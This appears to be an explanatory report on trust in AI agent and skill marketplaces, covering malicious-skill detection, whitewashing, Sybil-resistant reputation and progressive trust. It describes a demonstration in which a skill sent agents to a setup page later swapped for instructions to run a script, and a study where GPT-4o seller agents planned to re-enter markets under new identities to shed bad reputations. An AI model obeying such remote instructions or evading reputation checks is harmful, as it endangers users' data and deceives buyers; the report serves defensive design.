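In a demonstration published in June 2026, the security firm AIR showed how a skill can become dangerous without any change to its files (The Hacker News, 2026). AIR's skill, brand-landingpage, offered to design a web page and sent the agent to an outside site for setup instructions. AIR controlled the site, which at first led to genuine documentation. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a real attacker could have used the same method to read files or move data.

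AIR says that it reached roughly 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts, and could have taken full control of every one. It also says that every scanner it tried had marked the skill safe. The Hacker News points out that nobody has independently confirmed the number, the corporate accounts or the claim of full control, and that AIR was launching its own skill marketplace.

There is stronger evidence for the attack's method than for its scale. The Hacker News confirms that the scanners AIR named judged only the submitted package, and reports that others have independently demonstrated the same weakness. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the skill's main file, which was still public in September, and found no malicious line in it. The instructions would have suited an honest skill except for the address, which belonged to AIR rather than to Google, whose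 design tool the skill supposedly used.

Rescanning does not solve this if the scanner looks only at the package, because its files have not changed. A marketplace could also check the linked pages, but their owner could change them again after each check. It could ban outside instructions, but that would exclude legitimate skills that point to up-to-date documentation. ESET reports that real malicious skills also often look benign at first and turn harmful two or more stages later.

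The gap is wider for hired agents. A marketplace can give an agent test jobs before listing it, but the operator can change the model, instructions or harness the next day, and the marketplace has no stored copy to compare with the changed agent.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

Suppose a marketplace ran a detector with SkillDetonate's rates on a collection like the one ESET analysed, with 900,000 skills of which 3,000 are malicious. At 87% detection, it would flag 2,610 malicious skills and miss 390. At a 2% false alarm rate, it would also flag 17,940 of the 897,000 harmless ones. Only about one in eight of the 20,550 flagged skills would be malicious.

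If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is very small, there are so many harmless skills that *f* matters more than *d*. Perfect detection would raise the share of correct flags only from one in eight to one in seven, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to more than one in five.

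The example is only illustrative, because its figures come from different samples. The 87% comes from real malicious skills, the 2% from synthetic benign ones, and the number of malicious skills from ESET's own scanning. The 2% is also imprecise, since three errors in 150 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.4% to 5.7% (95% confidence interval). About two in five flags would be correct if the true rate were 0.4%, and about one in twenty if it were 5.7%.

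The share of malicious skills also varies between collections. *Technical Report* (2026), for instance, confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills. The table applies the same 87% and 2% to several published counts.

| Skills examined | Malicious | Share malicious | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESET: 900,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% | 13% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*: 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% | 29% |
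| *Technical Report*: 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | 46% |

A marketplace can raise the share of flags that are right by using a quick check to choose which skills to run in the sandbox. *Beyond Maliciousness* describes an earlier study that collected 98,380 skills and ran only the 4,287 that a static scan had marked as suspicious. That study labelled 157 skills malicious, which is 0.16% of the whole collection but 3.7% of the skills it ran. With the same detector, about 62% of flags in the smaller group would be right. In practice the figure would probably be lower, because harmless skills that look suspicious are more likely to cause false alarms. The sandbox also can't catch malicious skills that the first check misses, because they are never run there.

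Scanning time is another reason for the same arrangement. At 153 seconds per skill, one sandbox would take more than four years to run all 900,000, and a hundred would take 16 days. Rescanning a large registry daily is practical with a static scanner but much harder with a sandbox.

### Where entry checks help, and where limits take over

Entry checks are good at removing known malware and mass-produced copies before many people install them. They also help a marketplace decide which skills to send to human reviewers. A warning that is right one time in eight is useful for that purpose, but a marketplace that banned every flagged skill in the example would exclude almost 18,000 harmless ones. It would do better to keep each flagged skill tightly restricted until someone has reviewed it.

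Screening has not kept malicious skills out of ClawHub. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five that the registry had not blocked. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts after receiving the report. *From Instructions to Exploits* confirmed 627 malicious skills in a collection made in April, more than two months after the VirusTotal partnership began, although some of these skills may already have carried warnings.

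A marketplace can limit what newcomers do after entry without knowing which ones are hostile. In the worked example, nobody can tell the 390 missed skills apart from the hundreds of thousands of harmless ones that also passed, but the missed skills can do much less damage without access to passwords, payments or private files. The same applies to hired agents.

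## Why must a newcomer start with little trust?

A marketplace cannot tell a genuine newcomer from a banned seller with a new name. If it treated both well, a seller could cheat, return under a new name and carry on as before, which is called whitewashing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that when names are free, some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable, and that it disadvantages honest newcomers. The argument is weaker for software agents, because an attacker can prepare spare identities in advance at little cost.

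### A game with replaceable names

Friedman and Resnick model a large community whose members meet in random pairs each period. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect, which in a market would mean dealing honestly or cheating. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If both defect, each earns 0. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 2 and leaves the other with −1. Defecting always earns a player 1 more in that meeting, so only the prospect of worse treatment later can make honesty worthwhile.

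After each period, a fraction α of the players leave for good and the same number arrive. With α at 0.1, a player stays for ten periods on average. Everyone can see the full history of every name. But players can change their names for free, and nobody can then tell them from new arrivals.

If names were permanent, a mild rule would be enough to deter cheating. Players would cooperate with newcomers and with anyone in good standing, and defect for one period against anyone who had just broken the rule. A cheat would gain 1 and then lose 2. When new names are free, the cheat can return as a newcomer and escape the punishment.

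The community could instead threaten to stop cooperating forever if anyone cheats. In theory, this sustains full cooperation even with free names, but a single malicious player, or an honest one who makes a mistake, would end it. Punishing everyone for a limited time does not work either, because in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

### Newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick's solution, a rule called "paying your dues", rewards good records instead of punishing bad ones. When a newcomer meets a veteran in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran may defect. After one period the newcomer becomes a veteran. A veteran who cheats has no better option than to start again as a newcomer under a new name.

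The dues need only be large enough to cancel the gain of 1 from cheating. The cheat remains in the game next period with probability 1 − α. It then usually meets a veteran and earns −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If it meets another newcomer, it loses 1 because it can no longer collect dues. If veterans collect dues in a share *q* of periods, the expected loss in a large population is *q*(1 − α)(2 − α), which must be at least 1 to cancel the gain. If α is 0.1, veterans must collect dues in about 58% of periods.

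When mistakes are rare, the average payoff per period is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players replaced each period, compared with 1 under full cooperation. The shortfall is about 5% when a tenth of the players are replaced each period and 11% when a fifth are, so distrust lowers payoffs more in a marketplace with many newcomers.

Dues take various forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and card traders who expected the person without a reputation to send their card first.

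### Why no rule does much better

Friedman and Resnick also prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better when mistakes are rare but the population is large enough for some to occur regularly. Veterans must do better than newcomers on average, by enough that no one gains by cheating and coming back as a newcomer. Creating this gap reduces total payoffs least when veterans take advantage of newcomers, because the veteran gains part of what the newcomer loses.

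If a community demanded dues only after a period in which someone cheated, it would spare few honest newcomers, because in a large population someone defects in almost every period, if only by mistake.

The proof is awkward for progressive trust because Friedman and Resnick conclude that slow starts, in which newcomers deal only in small stakes, are less efficient than dues paid to veterans. But in their game, one defection reduces the victim's payoff by only 2. A hostile agent can steal the keys to a wallet or an employer's systems, and small stakes limit that damage in a way that dues do not.

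### Entry fees and names that cannot be replaced

A marketplace can charge the dues explicitly, as an entry fee for each name. If it shares the fees among existing members, the money is not wasted, and newcomers can have full trust from the start. But people differ in what they can afford. Friedman and Resnick give an example with α at 0.1, in which money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. Deterring the wealthy from cheating would require a fee of about 111, but a poor player earns only about 10 during an average stay and would never join. Fees also discourage people who expect to leave soon or only want to look around.

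Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A trusted intermediary issues each person at most one identifier per setting, such as a marketplace. People can still use ordinary names, but others distrust those who do, so using the special identifier amounts to a promise not to return under another name. Newcomers who make this promise need not start out distrusted. The intermediary checks that an applicant has not had an identifier before, then signs the new one without seeing it. This cryptographic method, called a blind signature, keeps the scheme private.

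The scheme requires everyone to have a digital key tied to their real identity, but someone could get extra identifiers by borrowing other people's keys. For agents, the identifier would have to belong to the principal, because anyone can copy an agent and give the copy a new key.

### How long must a newcomer wait?

One period of dues is enough in Friedman and Resnick's game because cheating gains so little. A simpler model shows how the wait depends on the gain. Suppose a veteran earns *v* per period, while a newcomer earns *u* for *n* periods and *v* after that. Sellers value income one period away at a fraction *d* of its value today. A veteran who cheats once for a gain *G* and returns next period under a new name then earns *u* instead of *v* for *n* periods. In today's terms, it loses

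(*v* − *u*)(*d* + *d*² + … + *dⁿ*) = (*v* − *u*)*d*(1 − *dⁿ*)/(1 − *d*).

Cheating does not pay if *G* is at most this amount.

If *v* = 10, *u* = 2, *d* = 0.95 and *G* = 50, the cheat loses 45.9 from a wait of seven periods, which is less than *G*, and 51.2 from a wait of eight. The marketplace therefore needs a wait of eight periods.

Every honest newcomer serves the same eight periods as a returning cheat. The newcomer's loss begins at once instead of a period later, so it comes to 53.9, out of the 200 that a seller with full trust from the start could expect. The cheat's penalty is always *d* times the newcomer's loss. To deter a gain of *G*, the marketplace must therefore make each honest newcomer lose at least *G*/*d*, which is slightly more than *G*.

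| Gain from cheating | Periods needed | Loss to each honest newcomer | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 30 | 15% |
| 50 | 8 | 54 | 27% |
| 100 | 21 | 106 | 53% |
| 150 | 85 | 158 | 79% |
| Over 152 | No wait is long enough | – | – |

The limit arises because distant income is worth so little today. However long the wait, the penalty never exceeds (*v* − *u*)*d*/(1 − *d*), which is 152 here. If a cheat can take more than that, the marketplace has to reduce the amount by limiting exposure for veterans as well as newcomers.

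Newcomers need much tighter limits because they have less to lose. An agent that cheats in its first period only has to restart its wait for promotion, so it is promoted one period later and loses 5.3 in the example. That loss rises to 23 if it cheats in the fourth period and 51 in the eighth. A marketplace can therefore safely raise an agent's exposure limit as its record grows, which is the economic case for granting trust in steps.

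### What happens when dues are too low

*Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems* (Wibral, 2014) tested the effect of replaceable names in a laboratory experiment. Buyers could send up to 10 units to a seller, the experimenter tripled the amount, and the seller chose how much to return. Buyers then rated the seller. In one market sellers kept their ratings, and in another they could erase them and reappear as new. Genuine newcomers joined both markets during the experiment.

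Buyers earned an average return of 61% in the market with permanent ratings, 36% in the one where sellers could erase ratings, and 16% in the one with no ratings, so even an erasable record probably helped. These differences are only moderately certain, because each market ran in just eight sessions and some comparisons narrowly missed statistical significance.

Where sellers could erase their ratings, buyers sent an average of 4.88 units to new sellers but only 3.29 to sellers with one more bad rating than good. Sellers with that record could therefore gain by starting again, and 86% did. Buyers' distrust of newcomers was too weak to stop this whitewashing, but it still hurt honest newcomers, because sellers without ratings received about 1.8 units less than in the market with permanent records.

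A scoring system can create the same incentive by accident. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a reputation design in which a new agent starts with a score of 2/3 and one false report lowers it to 1/2. The agent would then need two valid reports to return to 2/3, or it could return immediately if it were able to replace its name. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, argues that a new identity must be worth less than a damaged one, and warns that otherwise harsher penalties give offenders more reason to drop their names.

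To keep dues as small as possible, *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) proposes giving newcomers the highest starting reputation at which agents still gain nothing by whitewashing. *Resource allocation in Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2015) suggests adjusting the starting reputation to the level of whitewashing. Both ideas would spare honest newcomers unnecessary dues, but a marketplace would struggle to apply the second because, as Wibral points out, identity changes are hard to observe outside the laboratory.

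### Who bears the cost, and does it favour incumbents?

The dues are hardest on honest sellers who have little money or plan to stay only a short time. An established company can use other income to support a new agent through eight periods of low earnings, while an independent developer may give up. A seller who plans to stay for only eight periods never reaches the higher rate. Buyers also lose when a better agent never gets the chance to prove itself.

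Incumbents benefit from weaker competition, and in Friedman and Resnick's game they also collect the dues. Their lead need not reflect merit. *Arbitrary Inequality in Reputation Systems* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2016) reports an experiment with 336 people, in which participants took turns choosing which of four partners to trust, if any. When partners could profit from cheating, 59% of choices went to the partner last seen behaving honestly, compared with 25% expected by chance. After five honest results in a row, participants always chose that partner. When partners could not profit from cheating, the 59% fell to 17%, so the preference came from fear of abuse. In some groups, two pairs of participants could not see each other's results, and the pairs often settled on different favourites, so chance had decided which partners became incumbents.

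The way a marketplace assigns work can reduce this advantage. In the agent-based model of *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games*, reputation almost always narrowed payoff gaps when partners changed at random. A marketplace could therefore assign some low-risk jobs at random among qualified newcomers. Otherwise, a rule that promotes agents after eight completed jobs could keep honest newcomers waiting indefinitely, because buyers prefer sellers who already have a record.

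### Which assumptions hold for software agents?

In the dues model, anyone who cheats must start again from nothing. Someone who operates software agents can avoid this by running a second agent that completes its wait while the first is still trading. When the first agent cheats, the operator moves its business to the second and continues to earn 10 per period. The operator avoids the penalty of 51 and bears only the cost of preparing the spare, which in the example earns 2 per period while it waits.

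Making newcomers wait is an especially weak test, because an unused identity costs almost nothing to keep. The empty package names that Zenity Labs found suggest that attackers already stockpile listings. Requiring completed work for paying customers makes each spare identity more expensive, unless the attacker's other identities pose as the customers in a Sybil attack. An attacker can also get around a limit on each newcomer by using many identities. If each newcomer may put 5 units at risk, an attacker with 100 new identities can take 500. Prost likewise argues that limits on activity work only if identities cost something.

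Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) note in *Tempting the Agent* that an agent may still need time to rebuild demand after misconduct, even if a new name is easy to get. The delay preserves some of the deterrent, and it protects a marketplace best when customers value a long record and the attacker has no spare identity that already has one.

The model also assumes that the cheat cares about future honest income. With *d* at 0.8 instead of 0.95, the largest possible penalty falls from 152 to 32, so no waiting period is long enough to deter a cheat who would gain 50. An attacker who wants only to steal credentials and leave has no honest income to protect, so low initial trust limits the theft but does not discourage the attempt.

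Friedman and Resnick assume everyone can see each player's past conduct, but the altered Paperclip skills went unnoticed for three weeks. If a marketplace detects only half of all cheating, the expected penalty halves, and deterring a gain of 50 takes 21 periods instead of eight.

AI sellers may also discover whitewashing without anyone suggesting it. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market whose buyers and sellers were agents running GPT-4o, now an old model. They questioned the sellers before the sellers acted, and detected an intention to re-enter under a new identity at an average rate of 63.4% over five runs. The researchers had told the agents to pursue profit in a market where misrepresenting quality paid more than honesty, but had not instructed them to exploit the reputation system.

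## Can reputation scores survive an attacker with many identities?

A reputation score that gives every reviewer equal weight can't survive this attack, because the attacker can create as many reviewers as it likes. It is safer for a buyer to count only the trust that reaches a seller through participants the buyer already has reason to trust. The number of fake identities then doesn't matter. But the buyer has to choose the right participants to trust first, and honest newcomers have no score until someone in the network deals with them.

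### Why counting identities does not count participants

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that practical systems cannot rule out Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, unless an authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party. His model favours defenders by assuming that every message arrives and nobody can forge another's identity. But participants know each other only through messages, so two of them can prove directly that they are separate only by doing something that one alone could not, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

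A marketplace would have to make the puzzle easy enough for its weakest honest member, so an attacker with 50 times that member's computing power could pass as 50 participants. Because marketplaces admit newcomers continuously, they test them one after another, and an attacker can solve one puzzle and then reuse the same machine for the next, with no limit on the number of identities. Each identity still takes computing work to create, much as an entry fee would make each one cost money.

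Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, an attacker with five accepted identities can vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with the resources for only one identity can get several accepted if honest members test newcomers at different times. It can show a different identity to each group of five members, and each group will vouch for the one it tested. With 100 honest members, the attacker gets 20 identities.

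Douceur concluded that a system without an authority is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same moment, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of hostile participants. He considered these conditions unrealistic in a large system. An authority that certifies identities could solve the problem in principle, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate.

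### Scores that treat everyone alike

A marketplace can tolerate fake identities if they bring their owner no benefit. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) modelled participants as points in a network, linked by trust, and proved that no symmetric reputation rule eliminates that benefit. Symmetric rules, such as average star ratings and customer counts, depend only on the pattern of links, so swapping the participants' names would not change the scores.

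An attacker can copy the whole network by creating one fake identity for each real participant and linking the fakes to each other in the same way. The best-rated real seller then has a matching fake, and a rule that uses only the pattern of links must give both the same score. The attack fails only if the rule scores everyone equally, which makes the rule useless. On a public blockchain, the attacker can read the network it needs to copy.

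An asymmetric rule measures trust from a chosen starting point, such as the buyer. The copied network gains nothing, because no trust leads into it from that point. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which rules based on paths or flows of trust resist Sybils. The conditions require that an attacker can't raise its score by using extra identities to lengthen a path or split it into several.

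A trusted starting point is not enough without such conditions. EigenTrust, a 2003 algorithm for file-sharing networks, weights each participant's ratings by that participant's own score and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. In each round it returns a fixed share of all trust, say 10%, to participants chosen in advance. Suppose honest participants direct an amount *F* of trust to an attacker in every round. If the attacker passes it all on and none comes back, its score is 0.9*F*. If it instead runs two identities that rate only each other, the trust circulates between them and their combined score *T* settles where *T* = 0.9(*T* + *F*), which gives *T* = 9*F*. The second identity therefore raises the attacker's score tenfold, and further identities do not raise it any more.

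### What happened on ERC-8004

ERC-8004, the standard for registering agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a token that points to a file describing it. Owners can transfer these tokens, so an attacker could presumably buy an established identity along with its record. In the reputation registry, anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can post a number about the agent, labelled with what it measures. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by a validator who repeats the task with a stake at risk.

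In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the launches in January and February to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry in live use. Most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders. The study counts an agent as live if it has a valid description file that declares at least one service, whether or not the service works, so even the small shares in the table may be too high.

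| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Live agents (declared service) | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
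| Rated agents with no feedback after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The costs are low because most agents have few ratings and posting a rating costs only the blockchain's fee. If the maximum rating is 100, raising the average of an agent with *n* ratings from *m* to 90 takes *n*(90 − *m*)/10 perfect ratings, rounded up. One is enough for an agent with three ratings averaging 87, and for the median agent on each chain. The registry doesn't actually enforce that maximum. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero.

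These figures describe a plain average over all reviewers, which the standard warns against. Buyers are meant to choose whose feedback to count, with help from services that rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues report that this layer of services does not yet exist. They recommend using a median or trimmed average, which would stop a single extreme rating from deciding the score. This would not be enough on BSC and Base, where flagged reviewers wrote over 90% of the feedback and would usually control the median too. The researchers also recommend limiting the influence of each principal and tying each review to a verifiable payment or task. On every chain, at least 98.7% of the feedback included no evidence of a payment or task.

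### How reliable is the Sybil count?

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by tracing who first sent each reviewer's account the currency it needed for fees. They flagged groups of reviewers whose funding led back to the same account, on one chain or across several. They did not count smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as funders, because many unrelated people may receive money through the same one.

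The behaviour of some groups supports the method. One BSC account funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, roughly three-quarters of all feedback on that chain. Of their scores, 73% were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewer accounts through a contract. Each gave ten agents a perfect score, and 79 of them made no further transactions. The main count ignores funding through contracts, so it can miss groups like this one. It can also miss an attacker who funds each account from a different source.

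But shared funding does not prove shared control. Independent customers of one cryptocurrency exchange could all receive their first funds from the exchange's account, and a platform might pay the first fees for its users. Xiong and colleagues call the groups candidates for coordinated campaigns when describing their method, but in the abstract they present the flagged share as showing coordinated Sybil behaviour. They do not estimate how many independent reviewers they flagged by mistake.

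Their payment data raise the same doubt. On Base, 770 reviews came with a claimed proof of payment, and the method flagged 713 of them, or 92.6%, the same share as for reviews without evidence. Yet the researchers found the cited payment on the blockchain for 669 of the 770, so at least 612 flagged reviews cited a payment that took place. Attackers may have paid themselves or cited other people's payments, but some of these reviewers may have been real customers.

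Not all the flagged feedback looks like an attempt to promote sellers. Among affected agents that also had other feedback, it raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 points on BSC. On Base, flagged reviewers rated 11,618 agents that did not link to a description file, which looks more like indiscriminate automated activity than advertising. The evidence that buyers should not rely on the raw scores is strong, but the share of Sybils is much less certain. The study covers only the standard's first months, and *AgentValve* cites a count of more than 550,000 registered identities by October 2026.

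### How trust flows through a network

Flow-based systems give each link in the network a capacity, the amount of trust one participant extends to another. A buyer's trust in a seller is the most trust that can flow from the buyer to the seller without exceeding any link's capacity. Suppose the furniture shop's agent has dealt with two other agents, A and B. Both have dealt with C, an honest seller, and with M, a seller that an attacker controls.

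| From | To | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | A | $10 |
| Shop | B | $6 |
| A | C | $8 |
| B | C | $4 |
| A | M | $3 |
| B | M | $2 |

The shop can trust C with $12, of which $8 flows through A and $4 through B. It can trust M with only $5. The attacker now creates 1,000 more identities and links them to M and to each other, each link with a capacity of $1 million. Every path from the shop to these identities still has to use the link from A to M or the link from B to M. Those two links have a combined capacity of $5, so the shop's trust in all 1,000 identities together is at most $5. A set of links that separates two parts of a network is called a cut, and the flow across a cut cannot exceed its capacity.

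To keep the attacker from using the same $5 several times, the system can reserve capacity for each payment. If the shop pays one fake seller $4, using $3 of capacity through A and $1 through B, only $1 remains, and the system refuses a $2 payment to another fake. If the shop reports fraud, the system removes the reserved capacity from every link that carried it. The link from the shop to A falls to $7 and the link to B falls to $5, so A and B lose standing for having trusted M. The honest seller also suffers slightly, because the shop can now trust C with only $11.

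The attacker can raise the $5 limit only by getting honest participants to trust it more, which it might do by delivering good work for a while. Flow limits therefore protect against many identities but not against a patient attacker. Anduin and AgentValve apply flow limits to agents, and both draw on Bazaar, a 2011 design for limiting fraud in online marketplaces.

### Anduin: ranking sellers by payments

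*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds the network from payments instead of reviews. Its dataset contains 66 million payments made over the 157 days to 26 August 2026 through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services automatically. The payments totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

Anduin starts with the sellers a buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and then finds the other sellers those customers pay. Trust flows along this route, limited by the amount paid at each step. An attacker can create fake customers who pay its own seller for only the cost of fees, because the money stays with the attacker. But to connect these customers to the buyer, it has to spend money at sellers the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's score cannot exceed the amount it spends there, however many identities it creates.

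They tested three versions of the score. In one example, a buyer has paid a known seller $4. Two other customers have paid both that seller and a new one. The first paid each seller $8, and the second paid each $1. The new seller's basic flow score is 4, because the buyer's $4 payment limits it. The "amplified" version doubles that limit because two customers connect the sellers, which gives a score of 8. The basic version often gave several sellers the same score, while the amplified one separated them better.

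To measure how useful the scores are, the researchers looked at 813 buyers who paid an established seller for the first time in the 30 days after 21 June. The amplified score ranked the buyer's chosen seller first, out of an average of 381 candidates, in 22.8% of cases. Ranking sellers by their total number of customers did so in 3.7% of cases, and counting only customers who share a known seller with the buyer, a standard recommendation method, did so in 23.2%. Anduin predicts choices no better than the standard method, so its advantage is its resistance to attack.

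Ramji and colleagues simulated an attack by adding a hostile seller and fake customers to the real payment record. They then calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to rank first for all 813 buyers. Under the amplified score, the attacker would have to spend $8,259, which is 20% of what those buyers had spent in total and about 23 times the $358 needed under the standard method.

The 20% figure applies only to that ambitious goal. Reaching the top ten for every buyer would cost $1,145. Ranking first for the largest buyer alone, which had spent $12,612, would cost $291, or 2.3% of its spending. Even the full attack averages about $10 per buyer. That cost may deter fraud in a market of one-cent payments, but not an attacker who hopes to steal a company's credentials. The attacker may also be able to use what it buys from honest sellers, which would lower the net cost.

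The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer already uses, and that no honest customer connected to the buyer has paid the attacker. The second assumption is hard to rely on. Anduin records whether customers paid, but not whether they were satisfied. An attacker could raise its score at no cost by offering a useful service at first, or by deceiving a few customers into paying.

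### AgentValve: limiting what buyers can lose

Anduin ranks sellers, whereas AgentValve approves or blocks payments. A payment needs enough free capacity between buyer and seller, which the system reserves until the buyer gives feedback or a deadline passes. Positive feedback releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, with a capacity equal to the payment. Negative feedback destroys the reserved capacity. Neutral or missing feedback releases it without adding a link.

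A new seller pays a fee for its first link from a TrustRoot, a participant trusted from the start, and the fee sets the link's capacity. A $5 fee buys $5 of capacity, as long as the TrustRoot's budget for newcomers has not run out. If the seller takes a $5 payment and delivers nothing, and the buyer reports it, the seller has gained nothing overall. Splitting the fee among many identities does not buy more capacity. A new buyer's seed payment uses the TrustRoot's existing link to the seller, and positive feedback then creates the buyer's own link.

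*AgentValve* proves that the total honest buyers stand to lose to hostile sellers at any moment cannot exceed the capacity that honest participants extend to those sellers. The limit does not cover losses over time, because if buyers fail to notice a fraud before the deadline, the capacity becomes available again and the seller can repeat the fraud. The limit also covers only payments, so a hostile agent that steals a password could do far more damage.

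Reserving capacity lets hostile buyers attack by reporting good work as fraud, which can destroy trust between honest participants. AgentValve limits this damage in proportion to what the attackers have paid honest sellers. With routes of up to ten links, they can destroy at most $9 of capacity for each dollar paid. Hostile buyers can also tie up capacity by withholding feedback until the deadline, and the design does not fully prevent this.

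The researchers built a network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They treated five parts of it as hostile and added up to 10,000 simulated Sybils to each. With the limit enforced, buyers' exposure did not change, but under two policies based on total feedback it grew in proportion to the number of Sybils. The proof already implies constant exposure, so the test shows that the software enforces the limit but not how the system would fare against real attackers.

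The results for ordinary payments are more useful for judging whether a marketplace could use the system. Of 100 sample payments across the Ethereum network, 44 were larger than the network could carry by any route, and only 50 went through even with generous limits on routes. Nearly all payments went through on denser synthetic networks, so the system would probably work better in a busy market than a new one. Processing a common payment on Ethereum costs about $0.04 to $0.21, which is at least four times the median payment in Anduin's data, although a cheaper blockchain could reduce the cost.

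### Who chooses the starting points?

Both designs depend on trust that they do not create. AgentValve assumes that every TrustRoot is honest, so whoever chooses the TrustRoots has some of the power of Douceur's central authority. A dishonest TrustRoot could give an attacker capacity without charging a fee. In Anduin each buyer has its own starting points, so there is no single authority to corrupt, but an attacker who took over a popular seller could reach all of that seller's customers. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes similar trade-offs between making a reputation system widely applicable, doing without trusted parties and resisting Sybils.

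A buyer that has never paid anyone has no starting points in Anduin, so Ramji and colleagues suggest starting with a curated list of sellers. A new seller has no score until a customer connected to the buyer pays it, however good its work is. AgentValve avoids this problem with its entry fee. A marketplace that does not want to charge a fee has to decide what to let an agent do while no one yet has reason to trust it.

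## How do progressive trust levels work?

Progressive trust raises an agent's permissions and exposure limit as its record grows, but it takes a long record to justify much trust. If a marketplace accepts an expected loss of $1 per task, 30 clean tasks justify putting about $10 at risk and 300 justify about $100, provided the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Good conduct on one kind of task is weaker evidence of good conduct on another, and an attacker can exploit a marketplace that treats the two kinds alike.

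### Where the idea comes from

In *A New Approach to Building Trust in Decentralized Systems* (2022), Christopher Allen dates the term "progressive trust" to his blog post *Progressive Trust* (2004). The post describes two strangers who meet at a conference. They start with evidence that is easy to get, such as business cards and mutual acquaintances. Before they meet again, they check some of it, but only as much as the risk warrants. Each then sees whether the other keeps small commitments, such as calling back when promised, before making larger ones. Allen wanted software to support the same gradual process instead of treating each party as either trusted or not.

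A later guide from Blockchain Commons, the organisation Allen founded, divides the process into eleven phases and illustrates them with the example of a homeowner hiring a cabinet maker. The homeowner checks her licence, calls former clients, weighs the risk and signs a contract. An inspector or arbitrator can step in afterwards. The guide explains how two parties reach and complete one deal, but it has no permission levels or exposure limits, so a marketplace has to add them.

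A marketplace that assigns every agent a level also departs from Allen's design, in which each party judges for itself. Such a marketplace runs a central registry of trusted parties, which Allen warns can become outdated, face coercion or favour the powerful. However, the registry lets customers pool their evidence. Thirty customers who have each hired the same agent once can draw on a record of 30 tasks instead of one.

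### What the marketplace has to decide

For each level, the marketplace decides what an agent may do and how much it may put at risk. It can enforce these limits easily when payments, messages or data pass through its own systems. It has little control over a skill once a customer installs it, but it can restrict the publisher. For example, it might limit how many skills a new account can publish, keep those skills off the trending list, or pause installs of a skill after a set number until someone has reviewed it.

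Promotion should depend on completed work for paying customers, not on the agent's age alone. Demotion has to be faster than promotion, because an agent with the keys to a wallet can empty it in one step. A marketplace could suspend an agent's access as soon as it receives a credible complaint, then investigate. Rivals would then have a reason to make false complaints, so the suspension should be short unless the investigation supports the complaint.

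Old evidence should also lose weight. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2025) describes two common methods. A sliding window keeps only the most recent tasks, say the last 100. A forgetting factor keeps every task but gives more weight to recent ones. If each new task reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 1%, a record of any length never counts for more than 100 tasks, because 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Either method therefore limits how much trust an agent can earn. Lygizou and Kalles add that forgetting at a fixed rate works poorly, because agents change at different speeds.

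If the marketplace discounts evidence only when new tasks arrive, an idle agent's record keeps its full weight. The marketplace needs a separate rule based on time, such as dropping an agent one level after six months without work.

When a developer replaces an agent's model, instructions or harness, the agent's earlier tasks may be a poor guide to what it will do next. A marketplace can use hashes to detect changes to a skill's files, but for a hired agent it has to either rely on the developer to report updates or look for changes in behaviour itself. Resetting the agent's record after every update would discourage developers from fixing security faults. A reasonable compromise would be to drop the agent one level and let it regain that level with a shorter run of clean tasks.

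### Discourse's five levels

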